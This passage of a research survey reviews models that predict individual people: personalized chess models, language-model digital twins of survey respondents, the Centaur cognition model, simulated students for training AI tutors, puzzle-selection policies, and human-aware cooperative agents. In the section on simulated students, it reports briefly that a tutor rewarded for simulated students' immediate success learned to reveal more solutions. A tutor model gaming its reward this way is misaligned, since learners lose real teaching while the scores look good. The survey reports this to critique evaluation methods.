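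The drop from 0.555 to 0.437 overstates the improvement in openings, because the distance expected by chance also fell, from 0.381 to 0.319. This second fall, which occurred because the personalized models' openings are easier to estimate from a few games, could account for about half of the drop.

Still, the match depends on who the players are. Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight re-ranking models to the eight names, and the correct assignment matched the real openings most closely. The correct assignment ranked lower at matching the real results, coming 143rd with the vectors that replace the rating and 8,096th with re-ranking.

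The openings two players reach seem to depend largely on each player's own habits. With re-ranking, personalizing one player reduced the distance by 0.053 and personalizing the other reduced it by 0.066. Personalizing both reduced it by 0.118, almost exactly the sum. If pairs of players had strong habits reserved for each other, models trained on their games against outsiders would miss them. Some of the remaining distance may come from such habits, but Hanna can't separate their effect from that of flaws in the individual models. The simulated players also never resigned or agreed to a draw. Grandmasters often do, and some may do so more readily against particular opponents.

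## Predicting one person's answers and choices outside games

Researchers can fit a chess model to one player because the player has left a record of thousands of similar decisions. Few people leave such a record of how they vote, shop or judge others. To predict those choices, researchers usually build a "digital twin" by asking a person about themselves and giving the answers to a language model, which has already learned from text how people tend to respond.

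### How developers make a twin

The simplest way to predict a person's answers is to put their interview transcript or survey answers in the prompt, instruct the model to respond as that person, and add a new question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so one model can simulate thousands of people.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on many people's records together with their answers to other questions. The target person's record usually still goes in the prompt. With or without fine-tuning, the record is an input to the same network for everyone, as a player's rating is in Maia-2.

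### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice, for about two hours each. The AI followed a fixed script about the person's life and views and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

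*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) restates the results from an earlier version of the study as normalized accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. On the General Social Survey, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. Twins given only demographic details scored 0.74. On the economic games, the interview twins scored 0.66.

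Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below gives completeness, which here means the share achieved of the possible improvement over always predicting the most common answer.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
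| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Predictions from demographics have a normalized score of 0.76, but they are almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interviews are much more accurate. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script, so the model couldn't simply look up those answers. The transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

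The interviews did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money.

Four of the researchers founded or hold equity in Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fifth cofounded a similar company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but made the revisions afterward.

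### Five hundred questions, then 19 new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing AI twins of particular people. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences. They held out 88 of these questions, which covered 17 tasks, and asked them again about two weeks after the last original survey. Each twin received its person's answers to the remaining questions.

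The twins were 71.7% accurate on the held-out questions, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers and 59.2% for random guessing. The normalized score was therefore 0.88, close to the interview results. Random guessing scored so high because numerical answers earned partial credit for being close.

Some of the errors were large and all in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those it infects and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Another experiment tested whether mentioning a high or low number would sway people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number swayed the people, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

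Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and put the same questions to their digital twins. Across 164 outcomes, they compared twins given the full record with simpler versions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
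|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. The twins' answers were also closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they represented. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's answers did.

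The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. They reproduced the effect of default options in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the original. This is a reason to test twins on unpublished questions.

### How both results can be true

As in chess, a model can score well just by predicting what people typically do. For survey answers, that means predicting the average answer to each question, called the item mean.

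Suppose three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and a model makes the same prediction for all of them.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy parties | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| I like paying taxes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average error is two-thirds of a point on a scale six points wide, so accuracy is 1 − 0.67/6, or 0.89. For each person, the predictions correlate with the answers at 0.87 or higher, because the model puts the statements in roughly the right order. But the predictions don't show who likes parties more, because the model predicts the same answer to each statement for all three people.

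Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interview study computed its correlations across questions for each person. They compute theirs across people for each question, so knowing the typical answer doesn't raise the correlation. Comparing across people is the relevant test for someone who wants to know which customers will buy a product.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a twin reflects something personal. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics answer 3 for both, and twins based on the full record answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point on average, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order.

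In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested how much of the reported accuracy comes from typical answers. They took predictions that earlier studies had released, or made them with those studies' released models, and compared them against a baseline that predicts the average of other participants' answers. They also subtracted the item mean from the real and predicted answers, then squared the correlation between the remainders. This gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions can explain.

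| Data | Language model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Share of personal differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline beat the twins in all four comparisons. On Twin-2K-500, its normalized score was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the twins. The baseline has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, which don't exist for a new question, so twins may still be useful there. But the result means that a normalized score near 0.9 is no evidence that a twin has captured what distinguishes one person from others.

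The remaining differences between people are not just noise. Using the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person's general tendency + person's response to this question + noise.

Some people give higher answers to most questions. This general tendency accounts for 6.4% of the variation around each question's average answer, and noise accounts for 38.8%. The other 54.8% consists of stable reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do. The twins recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it.

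The gains in the interview study are more convincing. Twins given both interviews and survey answers did more than 13 points better than guessing the most common answer. They also matched the real person's answers more often (73%) than an unpersonalized model's (64%), whereas Peng and colleagues found the opposite. Subject matter probably accounts for much of the difference. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also discussed in their interviews and other survey answers. The 19 new studies often covered topics that barely appeared in the information given to the twins. Ahn and colleagues found a similar split within Twin-2K-500. The twins' predictions of question-specific reactions explained 13.4% of the variation around the item means on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions.

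### What improves a twin

The relevance of the information about a person matters more than the amount. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested how well digital twins predicted a person's answers to a personality test when given different information about that person. Twins given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything. Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy.

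Existing records can work well when they cover similar subjects. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the figure from the 19 new studies. This was an easier test than those studies, because the held-out questions came from the same survey as the twins' information. In every comparison that used all the available information, twins given the raw question-and-answer history were more accurate than twins given a written summary of the person.

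A carefully organized summary may still do better than the raw history. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. In a test on 100 people from Twin-2K-500, this raised accuracy by about 1.2 points with each of two models. Most of the gain came from adding the preferences, and it was concentrated in questions about whether to buy a product at a given price, which made up a third of the score. With all 17 tasks weighted equally, the gain was statistically significant for only one of the models.

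*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), by the same team, used a program to search for the survey answers that best predict purchases. The program selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, with rules for when each set applies. The researchers tested this on 30 new people and 20 new products, using answers from two survey waves. Replacing the full history with the selected evidence raised accuracy from 57% to 62% on one wave and from 56% to 63% on the other. People gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time, so most of the gap between this accuracy and people's own consistency remains.

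Using a different model or changing the prompt has not closed the gap either. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none explained more of the personal differences than GPT-4.1 did.

Results on fine-tuning seem to conflict. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. But in the two comparisons by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuned twins recovered less of people's question-specific reactions than the original models did. In one comparison, fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's do, but the added variation mostly didn't match how the individual people differed.

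The social-science experiments suggest that fine-tuning can help a lot when the developer already has many people's answers to the question, but may not help at all when the question is new. One fine-tuned model accounted for 7.6% of the differences between people in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% in new ones. A model without this training accounted for 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

Average scores can also hide poor predictions for unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did best on people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, the models often gave near-average answers, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Adding more posts did not reliably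 reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

### Centaur, a model of people in experiments

*Centaur* (2024) describes a language model trained on people's choices instead of their self-descriptions. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled a dataset called Psych-101, which contains more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, by training small adapters that added 0.15% to its size. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices and not the wording of instructions. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict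 and capture human cognition*.

On participants held out of training, Centaur's log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models.

Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. One was a familiar learning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had people choose among three options with uncertain rewards, while the closest training experiments had two options. A third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur's log loss on the reasoning experiment was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama.

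Centaur adapts to individuals only within a session. Its input includes the person's earlier choices in that session, much as Maia-3's includes recent positions, so it can adjust its predictions for someone who is cautious or learns slowly. But it is still a population model, because it has no parameters for particular people and carries nothing over to their next session.

Adding facts about the person does not seem to improve this kind of prediction. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. They gave a range of language models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This had close to zero effect on every model's predictions. The earlier choices in a session may already contain most of the useful information,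 but the study didn't test that explanation. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the base for their twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1.

The 2026 study also found that language models became worse at predicting human choices after they were trained to follow instructions or to reason. The drop was larger in newer generations of models. Most digital twins are built on assistants trained in this way.

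*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's next choices well in tasks it was trained on but doesn't behave like them when it has to generate a whole session by itself. The study also used a card-sorting test from outside the training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. A specialized model predicted choices better than Centaur, which kept applying outdated rules more often than people did. Similarly, a chess model can predict single moves well and still play whole games at the wrong strength.

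In Binz and colleagues' own simulations, Centaur had explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two groups disagree even about one task that both used, so whether Centaur can stand in for participants is still disputed.

The other objection is that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging such a model requires examining its training data closely.

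In an interview with The New York Times (2025), Binz pointed to a game in which Centaur predicted human players with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%. Binz took this as a sign that the model had learned something important about human cognition. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model trained on human choices could show the same gap without representing how people think. The evidence from the 2026 study is stronger, but only about prediction. Centaur beat its base model on new tasks from Psych-201, so it had learned more than the patterns of its own training experiments. Someone who only wants good predictions may not need a theory of the mind, but a theory could help show which new situations the model will get wrong.

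### What people say and what they do

A chess model learns from the same kind of decision it has to predict. A player's record may contain hundreds of thousands of moves, all made under the same rules and with a result at stake. A digital twin's record usually contains one answer to each of several hundred questions, and the model has to infer from those answers how the person would respond to something else.

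A person's interview answers can help predict their other opinions, but predicting their actions is harder. In the interview study, the interviews improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices about real money. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values accurately without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

Language models' descriptions of themselves can also differ from their behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) assigned personas to models and compared the models' self-descriptions with their behavior in separate sessions. The personas often made the self-descriptions more distinct and more stable, but generally did not make the models' behavior match those descriptions. These personas did not represent real people, so the result is only indirect evidence about twins, but it suggests that a twin could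 describe its target's caution convincingly and still take risks the target would avoid.

Park and colleagues propose adding observed behavior to what people say about themselves. They cite a model that predicted people's later behavior from records of their everyday computer use, collected with consent.

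## Using models of learners to teach

To give good advice, a tutor has to predict what a learner will do now, which better choices the learner could manage, and how the learner will respond to the advice. Skill-conditioned chess models already predict the next move, and a tutor can raise the rating given to the model to see what slightly better players do. These models can't predict how a learner will respond to advice, because they learned from records of games, which include the moves but not a coach's comments.

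### When the strongest move is the wrong advice

Suppose a learner can play a sharp move or a simple one. The sharp move wins 80% of the time if the learner finds the right follow-up and 30% of the time otherwise. The simple move wins 55% of the time. If p is the probability that the learner finds the follow-up, the sharp move wins with probability

0.80p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.50p.

The sharp move is better than the simple one, which wins 55% of games, only if the learner finds the follow-up more than half the time. A learner who finds it 30% of the time would win 45% of games with the sharp move and should play the simple one. A learner who finds it 80% of the time would win 70% with the sharp move.

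An engine that assumes good play afterward will recommend the sharp move to both learners. A tutor can use a skill-conditioned model to estimate p, the probability that a learner plays the follow-up, by setting up the position after the sharp move and the opponent's reply and entering the learner's rating. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the true p is 0.45 and the model gives 0.55, the tutor wrongly recommends the sharp move, but the learner's chance of winning falls only from 55% to 52.5%.

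The same model can suggest what to teach next. If players rated 200 points higher find the follow-up 60% of the time, it is probably a suitable lesson for a learner who finds it 30% of the time. If they find it only 35% of the time, something else may be more urgent. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that the learner will pick up skills in the same order.

Advice also changes p. A hint that raises it from 0.30 to 0.60 makes the sharp move the better choice, with a 60% chance of winning. Telling the learner the follow-up would raise p almost to 1 in this game, but might not help the learner in a similar position next week. A tutor who cares about learning has to predict the effect on later games too.

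The Maia Chess website presents the project's models as suitable for training, game analysis and coaching, saying that players can learn from realistic decisions instead of perfect computer play. Players can also practice against Maia bots on Lichess. The project description on the Maia Chess website includes no evidence that people who use the models improve faster.

### Simulated students that read advice

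In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built models of individual students that can also take a tutor's comments as input. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and trained it in two stages.

In the pooled stage, the researchers fine-tuned one model per subject on the records of many students: 100 chess players, 200 learners of English and 200 math students. They then chose 60 students and continued training a separate copy for each, using only that student's records. The 30 chess players supplied 1,000 records each, the 15 math students 153 each, and the 15 English learners 73 each. Pooling improved accuracy. When the researchers replaced the pooled data for three chess players with repeated copies of each player's own records, move-matching accuracy fell from 51% to 46%.

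Four-fifths of the training records pair a problem with the student's answer. The rest contain a wrong answer, a tutor's comment on it, and the correct answer. Language models wrote the chess and math comments after receiving the correct answer, while the English comments are based on real teachers' corrections. Some comments state and explain the correction, and others, which the researchers call Socratic, contain only questions that lead toward it.

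The researchers scored the models on records held out of training. In chess, fidelity is how often the model picks the same move as the player. In English, it is how closely the rates and types of error in simulated essays match those in real ones. In math, it is how often the model picks the student's own answer to a multiple-choice question, right or wrong. Responsiveness is the share of mistakes that the model corrects after reading a comment.

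| Subject and measure | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 told to act as the student | Baseline (Maia-2 in chess, untrained Qwen elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, fidelity | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Chess, responsiveness | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| English, fidelity | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| English, responsiveness | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Math, fidelity | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Math, responsiveness | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

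StudentSim's large lead over GPT-5.4 in chess fidelity is misleading because StudentSim's prompt includes Maia-2's five most likely moves and their probabilities, while GPT-5.4's prompt does not. With that list, GPT-5.4 could have scored about 0.45 by copying the first move. StudentSim's six-point lead over Maia-2 is more informative and is close to what earlier individual models gained over population models.

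In math, the students answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so a program that always chose the correct answer would have had a fidelity of 0.71, higher than StudentSim's 0.64. StudentSim's math score is therefore not evidence that it has learned which mistakes a particular student makes.

Responsiveness is easier to achieve than fidelity. Maia-2 can't read comments, so its responsiveness score of 0.27 is how often it picks the engine's best move without them. When Yang and colleagues trained a chess model without any comments, it scored 0.17. Including comments in only 2.5% of the records raised this to 0.83. StudentSim corrected 99.6% of chess mistakes after comments that explained the error and gave the right move, and 76% after Socratic comments. GPT-5.4 corrected 97% after the explanatory comments and 52% after the Socratic ones, so StudentSim's advantage is mostly in working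 out what an indirect comment implies.

### Following advice is not the same as learning

The correct answers in these records come from an engine, an answer key or a teacher. None of the records shows what the student did after reading the comment. StudentSim can therefore learn which mistakes each student tends to make, but in the examples from which it learns to respond to advice, every student follows the advice perfectly. A perfect copy of a student who misunderstands half of all Socratic questions would score about 0.5 on them, lower than a model that always finds the intended answer.

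A tutor trained against such a model could earn a high reward for getting its advice followed, whether or not the advice teaches anything. The easiest way to earn that reward might be to give the answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors based on language models and warns that simulated students can make a tutor look better than it is because they are too easy to teach. It cites an experiment in which rewarding a tutor for simulated students' immediate success led it to reveal more solutions.

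A simulated student may also encode more than its answers show. When Maia-2 is set to a low rating, it still encodes much of the information it needs to find better moves. If StudentSim also encodes information that its answers don't show, a hint may bring out what is already in the model but a real beginner would have to learn.

Yang and colleagues defend their measure by comparing it to dynamic assessment, a kind of educational testing in which an examiner helps a learner and then measures how close the learner gets to a set standard. They argue that training a tutor requires a signal of whether the advice moved the student in the intended direction. Scoring the model against each student's actual next answer would mix that signal with the personal habits that fidelity already covers. It would also require real reactions to many kinds of advice, which are expensive to collect, though the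 researchers say future datasets could include them.

This is a reasonable argument for checking that a simulated student can follow a tutor at all. But in dynamic assessment, a learner's failure to improve after help is information about that learner. StudentSim's measure counts such a failure as the model's error, even if the real student would also have failed to improve.

### Training a tutor against the simulator

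Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. The tutor sees a position and a real player's mistake, then writes advice. The simulated student reads the advice and chooses a new move. If Stockfish scores the new move d centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) better than the old one, the basic reward is

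tanh(d / 500),

with d limited to between −1500 and 1500. An improvement of two and a half pawns earns 0.46, and an illegal move earns −1. Because the reward depends on the engine's score, the tutor can't profit from persuading the student to play a bad move. It can still profit from giving away a good one.

The full reward is this number multiplied by two factors, each between 0 and 1. The style factor falls if the advice doesn't sound Socratic, and the other falls if the advice seems to misdescribe the board. If a classifier gives the advice a 50% chance of being Socratic, the style factor is e⁻¹, or 0.37, which cuts the reward of 0.46 to 0.17.

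Eight competitive chess players then rated advice from three versions of the tutor without knowing which version had produced it. They made 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions, scoring guidance and personalization from 1 to 5.

| Tutor | Responses without a seriously misleading error | Guidance | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
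| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Most of StudentSim's advantage may come from the two factors that the GPT-5.4 version of the reward lacked. One directly penalized false statements about the board. The other favored Socratic advice, and the raters judged personalization for a student who prefers Socratic teaching. On the guidance rating, which this difference affects least, StudentSim led the GPT-5.4 version by only 0.23 points.

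Yang and colleagues reply that the extra factors depend on StudentSim because these factors use its internal numbers, and a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose its own. But they trained the style factor to imitate a simpler classifier that needs only the text of the advice, and they could have used that classifier with GPT-5.4 too. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of a better simulated student from that of a better reward.

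The tutor also trained against the pooled chess model, not any of the 30 individual models. The experiment therefore can't show whether modeling a particular student improves the teaching. It measured what strong players thought of the advice, and the researchers leave real students' learning to a later study.

### Comparing simulated reactions with real ones

*ParaStudent* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of data that StudentSim lacks. In an introductory programming course at Berkeley, students resubmit their code until it passes every test, and an AI tutor comments on each failed attempt. The researchers fine-tuned language models to predict a student's next version of the code from earlier versions and the tutor's comments. They trained the models on data from 445 students in one semester and tested them on data from 479 students in another.

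Another language model judged whether each sentence of feedback influenced the student's next edit and, if so, whether the student applied it correctly, and it judged the simulated edits the same way. The researchers then tested whether the simulations could distinguish work in which students applied feedback better than the median. Given one such series of attempts and one at or below the median, the best ParaStudent model scored the right one higher about 80% of the time, on problems absent from its training data. Models that were only instructed to act like students did so 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

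The gap was much smaller for whether students acted on feedback at all, at 80% compared with 76–77%. The instructed models failed mainly by fixing the code too well. They passed most tests from the first attempt, whereas real students started with low scores and improved gradually.

This is better evidence than StudentSim's responsiveness score, because the predictions are scored against what real students did, including their partial and mistaken responses. But each prediction is about feedback the student actually received, and a tutor choosing between two comments needs to know how the same student would react to each. ParaStudent could score well partly by recognizing which students struggle or which problems are hard, without predicting the effect of different comments. Niousha and colleagues propose a modest use, in which the simulations flag feedback for an instructor to check before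 students see it.

### Choosing the next puzzle

A tutor can also help by choosing what the learner practices, which doesn't require predicting how the learner will respond to an explanation. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a year of data from Chess.com, in which 3.1 million users made 1.5 billion attempts at 441,113 puzzles. The site picked puzzles at random from those within 200 points of the user's puzzle rating and lowered that range after failures.

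Offline reinforcement learning looks for a better policy using only records like these, without trying new choices on anyone. The researchers gave each attempt a reward of

(c / N) exp(0.002 (R_puzzle − R_user)),

where c is the number of correct moves out of N and the R's are ratings. Solving a puzzle at the user's own level earns 1, and solving one rated 200 points higher earns 1.49. Getting half the moves right in a puzzle rated 350 points higher also earns about 1.

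Their network takes a user's recent puzzles, results and ratings and gives a probability to every puzzle the site could serve next. For each puzzle a that the site served to a user in situation s, the loss is

−log π(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β).

Without the exponential, this would be behavioral cloning of the site's own choices. Q estimates the total reward that follows from serving that puzzle, V estimates the total reward expected in that situation, and β controls how much the difference between them affects the weight. With β = 1, a puzzle that leads to 0.7 more reward than expected gets about twice the usual weight. The policy therefore stays close to the old system but favors the choices that seemed to work.

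The researchers estimated the new policy's performance by reweighting the results for users they had kept out of training. If the new policy was three times as likely as the old one to serve a puzzle, the result of that attempt counted three times.

| User's puzzle rating | Estimated reward under Chess.com's system | Estimated reward under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
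| 1000–1500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| 1500 and above | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The estimated gains are large for beginners and close to zero for everyone rated above 1000. But they are gains in reward, which doesn't measure learning directly. A policy could get a higher reward by choosing puzzles that are easier for beginners than the puzzles' ratings suggest. The reweighting also adjusts for only one choice at a time and leaves each user's earlier history as the old system produced it, so it can't show whether practicing the new policy's puzzles would make users better at later ones.

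Nie and colleagues evaluated the policy using language models as judges, which they calibrated with eight strong players' ratings of 30 puzzles. They did not test the policy on learners because they expected it to be hard to recruit enough players and slow to measure a difference. The models rated the new policy's puzzles slightly more fun and slightly harder than the old system's. Their ratings showed no difference in how informative the puzzles were and no significant difference in quality.

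### Trials that measured learning

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a simpler kind of learner model. Students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with the same lessons and AI chatbot. Half received exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard, and a program chose the difficulty of each exercise for the other half.

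The program describes each student by a starting level, a highest reachable level and a learning speed. It keeps many guesses at these numbers and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's latest work. Some of its evidence comes from a language model, which assesses how many serious attempts an exercise took and how productively the student used the chatbot. The program then simulates many possible sequences of exercises, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and assigns its first exercise.

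Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI help. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive group completed about as many exercises as the comparison group but spent more time and made more attempts. This extra effort statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain, but Chung and colleagues did not assign effort at random, so it may not be the cause.

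This shows that a model of a learner can improve teaching without imitating the learner's answers. But the comparison was with a fixed order, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. A simple rule that lowers the difficulty after a failure, like Chess.com's, might have achieved some of the same gain.

Evidence of this quality is rare. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, ten measured what people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Many of the others never set out to measure learning. The trials show that AI tutors can help students learn, but a good conversation doesn't guarantee that they will. One tutor made students more engaged but didn't teach them significantly more in the short term than reading did.

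The StudentSim and ParaStudent experiments used simulated students that read advice but did not measure learning. Chung and colleagues did measure it, but without such students. None of these studies trained a tutor on simulated students and then tested what real students learned from it, so it is still an assumption that a more faithful simulated student produces a better teacher.

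## Building partners that fit the people they work with

A partner has to get good results with a person as they are, often at a first meeting, whereas a tutor tries to change how the person plays. An agent that has trained only with copies of itself can be very good at the task and still work badly with a person.

Suppose two players must each choose route A or route B without talking. If both take A, the team earns 10 points. If both take B, it earns 6, and if they choose differently, it earns nothing. Two copies of the same program can learn to take A every time and always earn 10. Now pair that program with a person who takes A only 20% of the time, perhaps out of habit. The team earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per round on average. With a program that takes B, it would earn 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If the person takes A with probability p, then A is the better choice only when

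10p > 6(1 − p),

which means p > 0.375.

Training a program against copies of itself causes less trouble in chess, where an opponent's mistake helps the program. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that in a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. They replace the copy with a model of human behavior during training and look for the policy that earns the most reward alongside it. The agent learns the best response to what the person is likely to do, rather than imitating the person.

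### A human model in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and divided the games into two halves. They used behavioral cloning on each half to make a model of human play, then used one model to train the AI partner and the other to stand in for a person during testing.

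Training with the human model from the start often failed because the agent let the model do the cooking and never learned to play well. So in four of the kitchens, the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model. The resulting agent did much better with the stand-in person than agents trained by self-play or in a population of three.

They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall lead over the self-play agent was significant (p = 0.01). But this analysis left out 41 games, including some in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the lead was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

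The self-play agent's failures were easy to see. In one kitchen it used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen it acted as if everyone would circulate in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A cloned model behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations. That variety might have helped whether or not the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

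### Many partners and no human data

Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) got good results from varying the AI training partners alone. In its method, fictitious co-play, 32 agents each learned by self-play from different random starting weights. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and finished. They froze these 96 versions and trained one more agent to do well with all of them. The partners varied in habits because of their starting weights and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

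The two-route game shows how a varied pool of partners can teach an agent to adapt. Suppose half the partners always take A and half always take B. An agent that always takes A averages 5 points per round. An agent that tries A once and then copies its partner's route averages 7.7, because over ten rounds it earns 100 points with an A partner and 54 with a B partner.

In a test with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, teams delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play or trained with a cloned human model (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred it to the agent trained with the human model, though the evidence for this was much weaker (p = 0.047). When the less skilled partners, which were untrained or half-trained, were left out of the training pool, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game in tests with a cloned human model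 standing in for a person.

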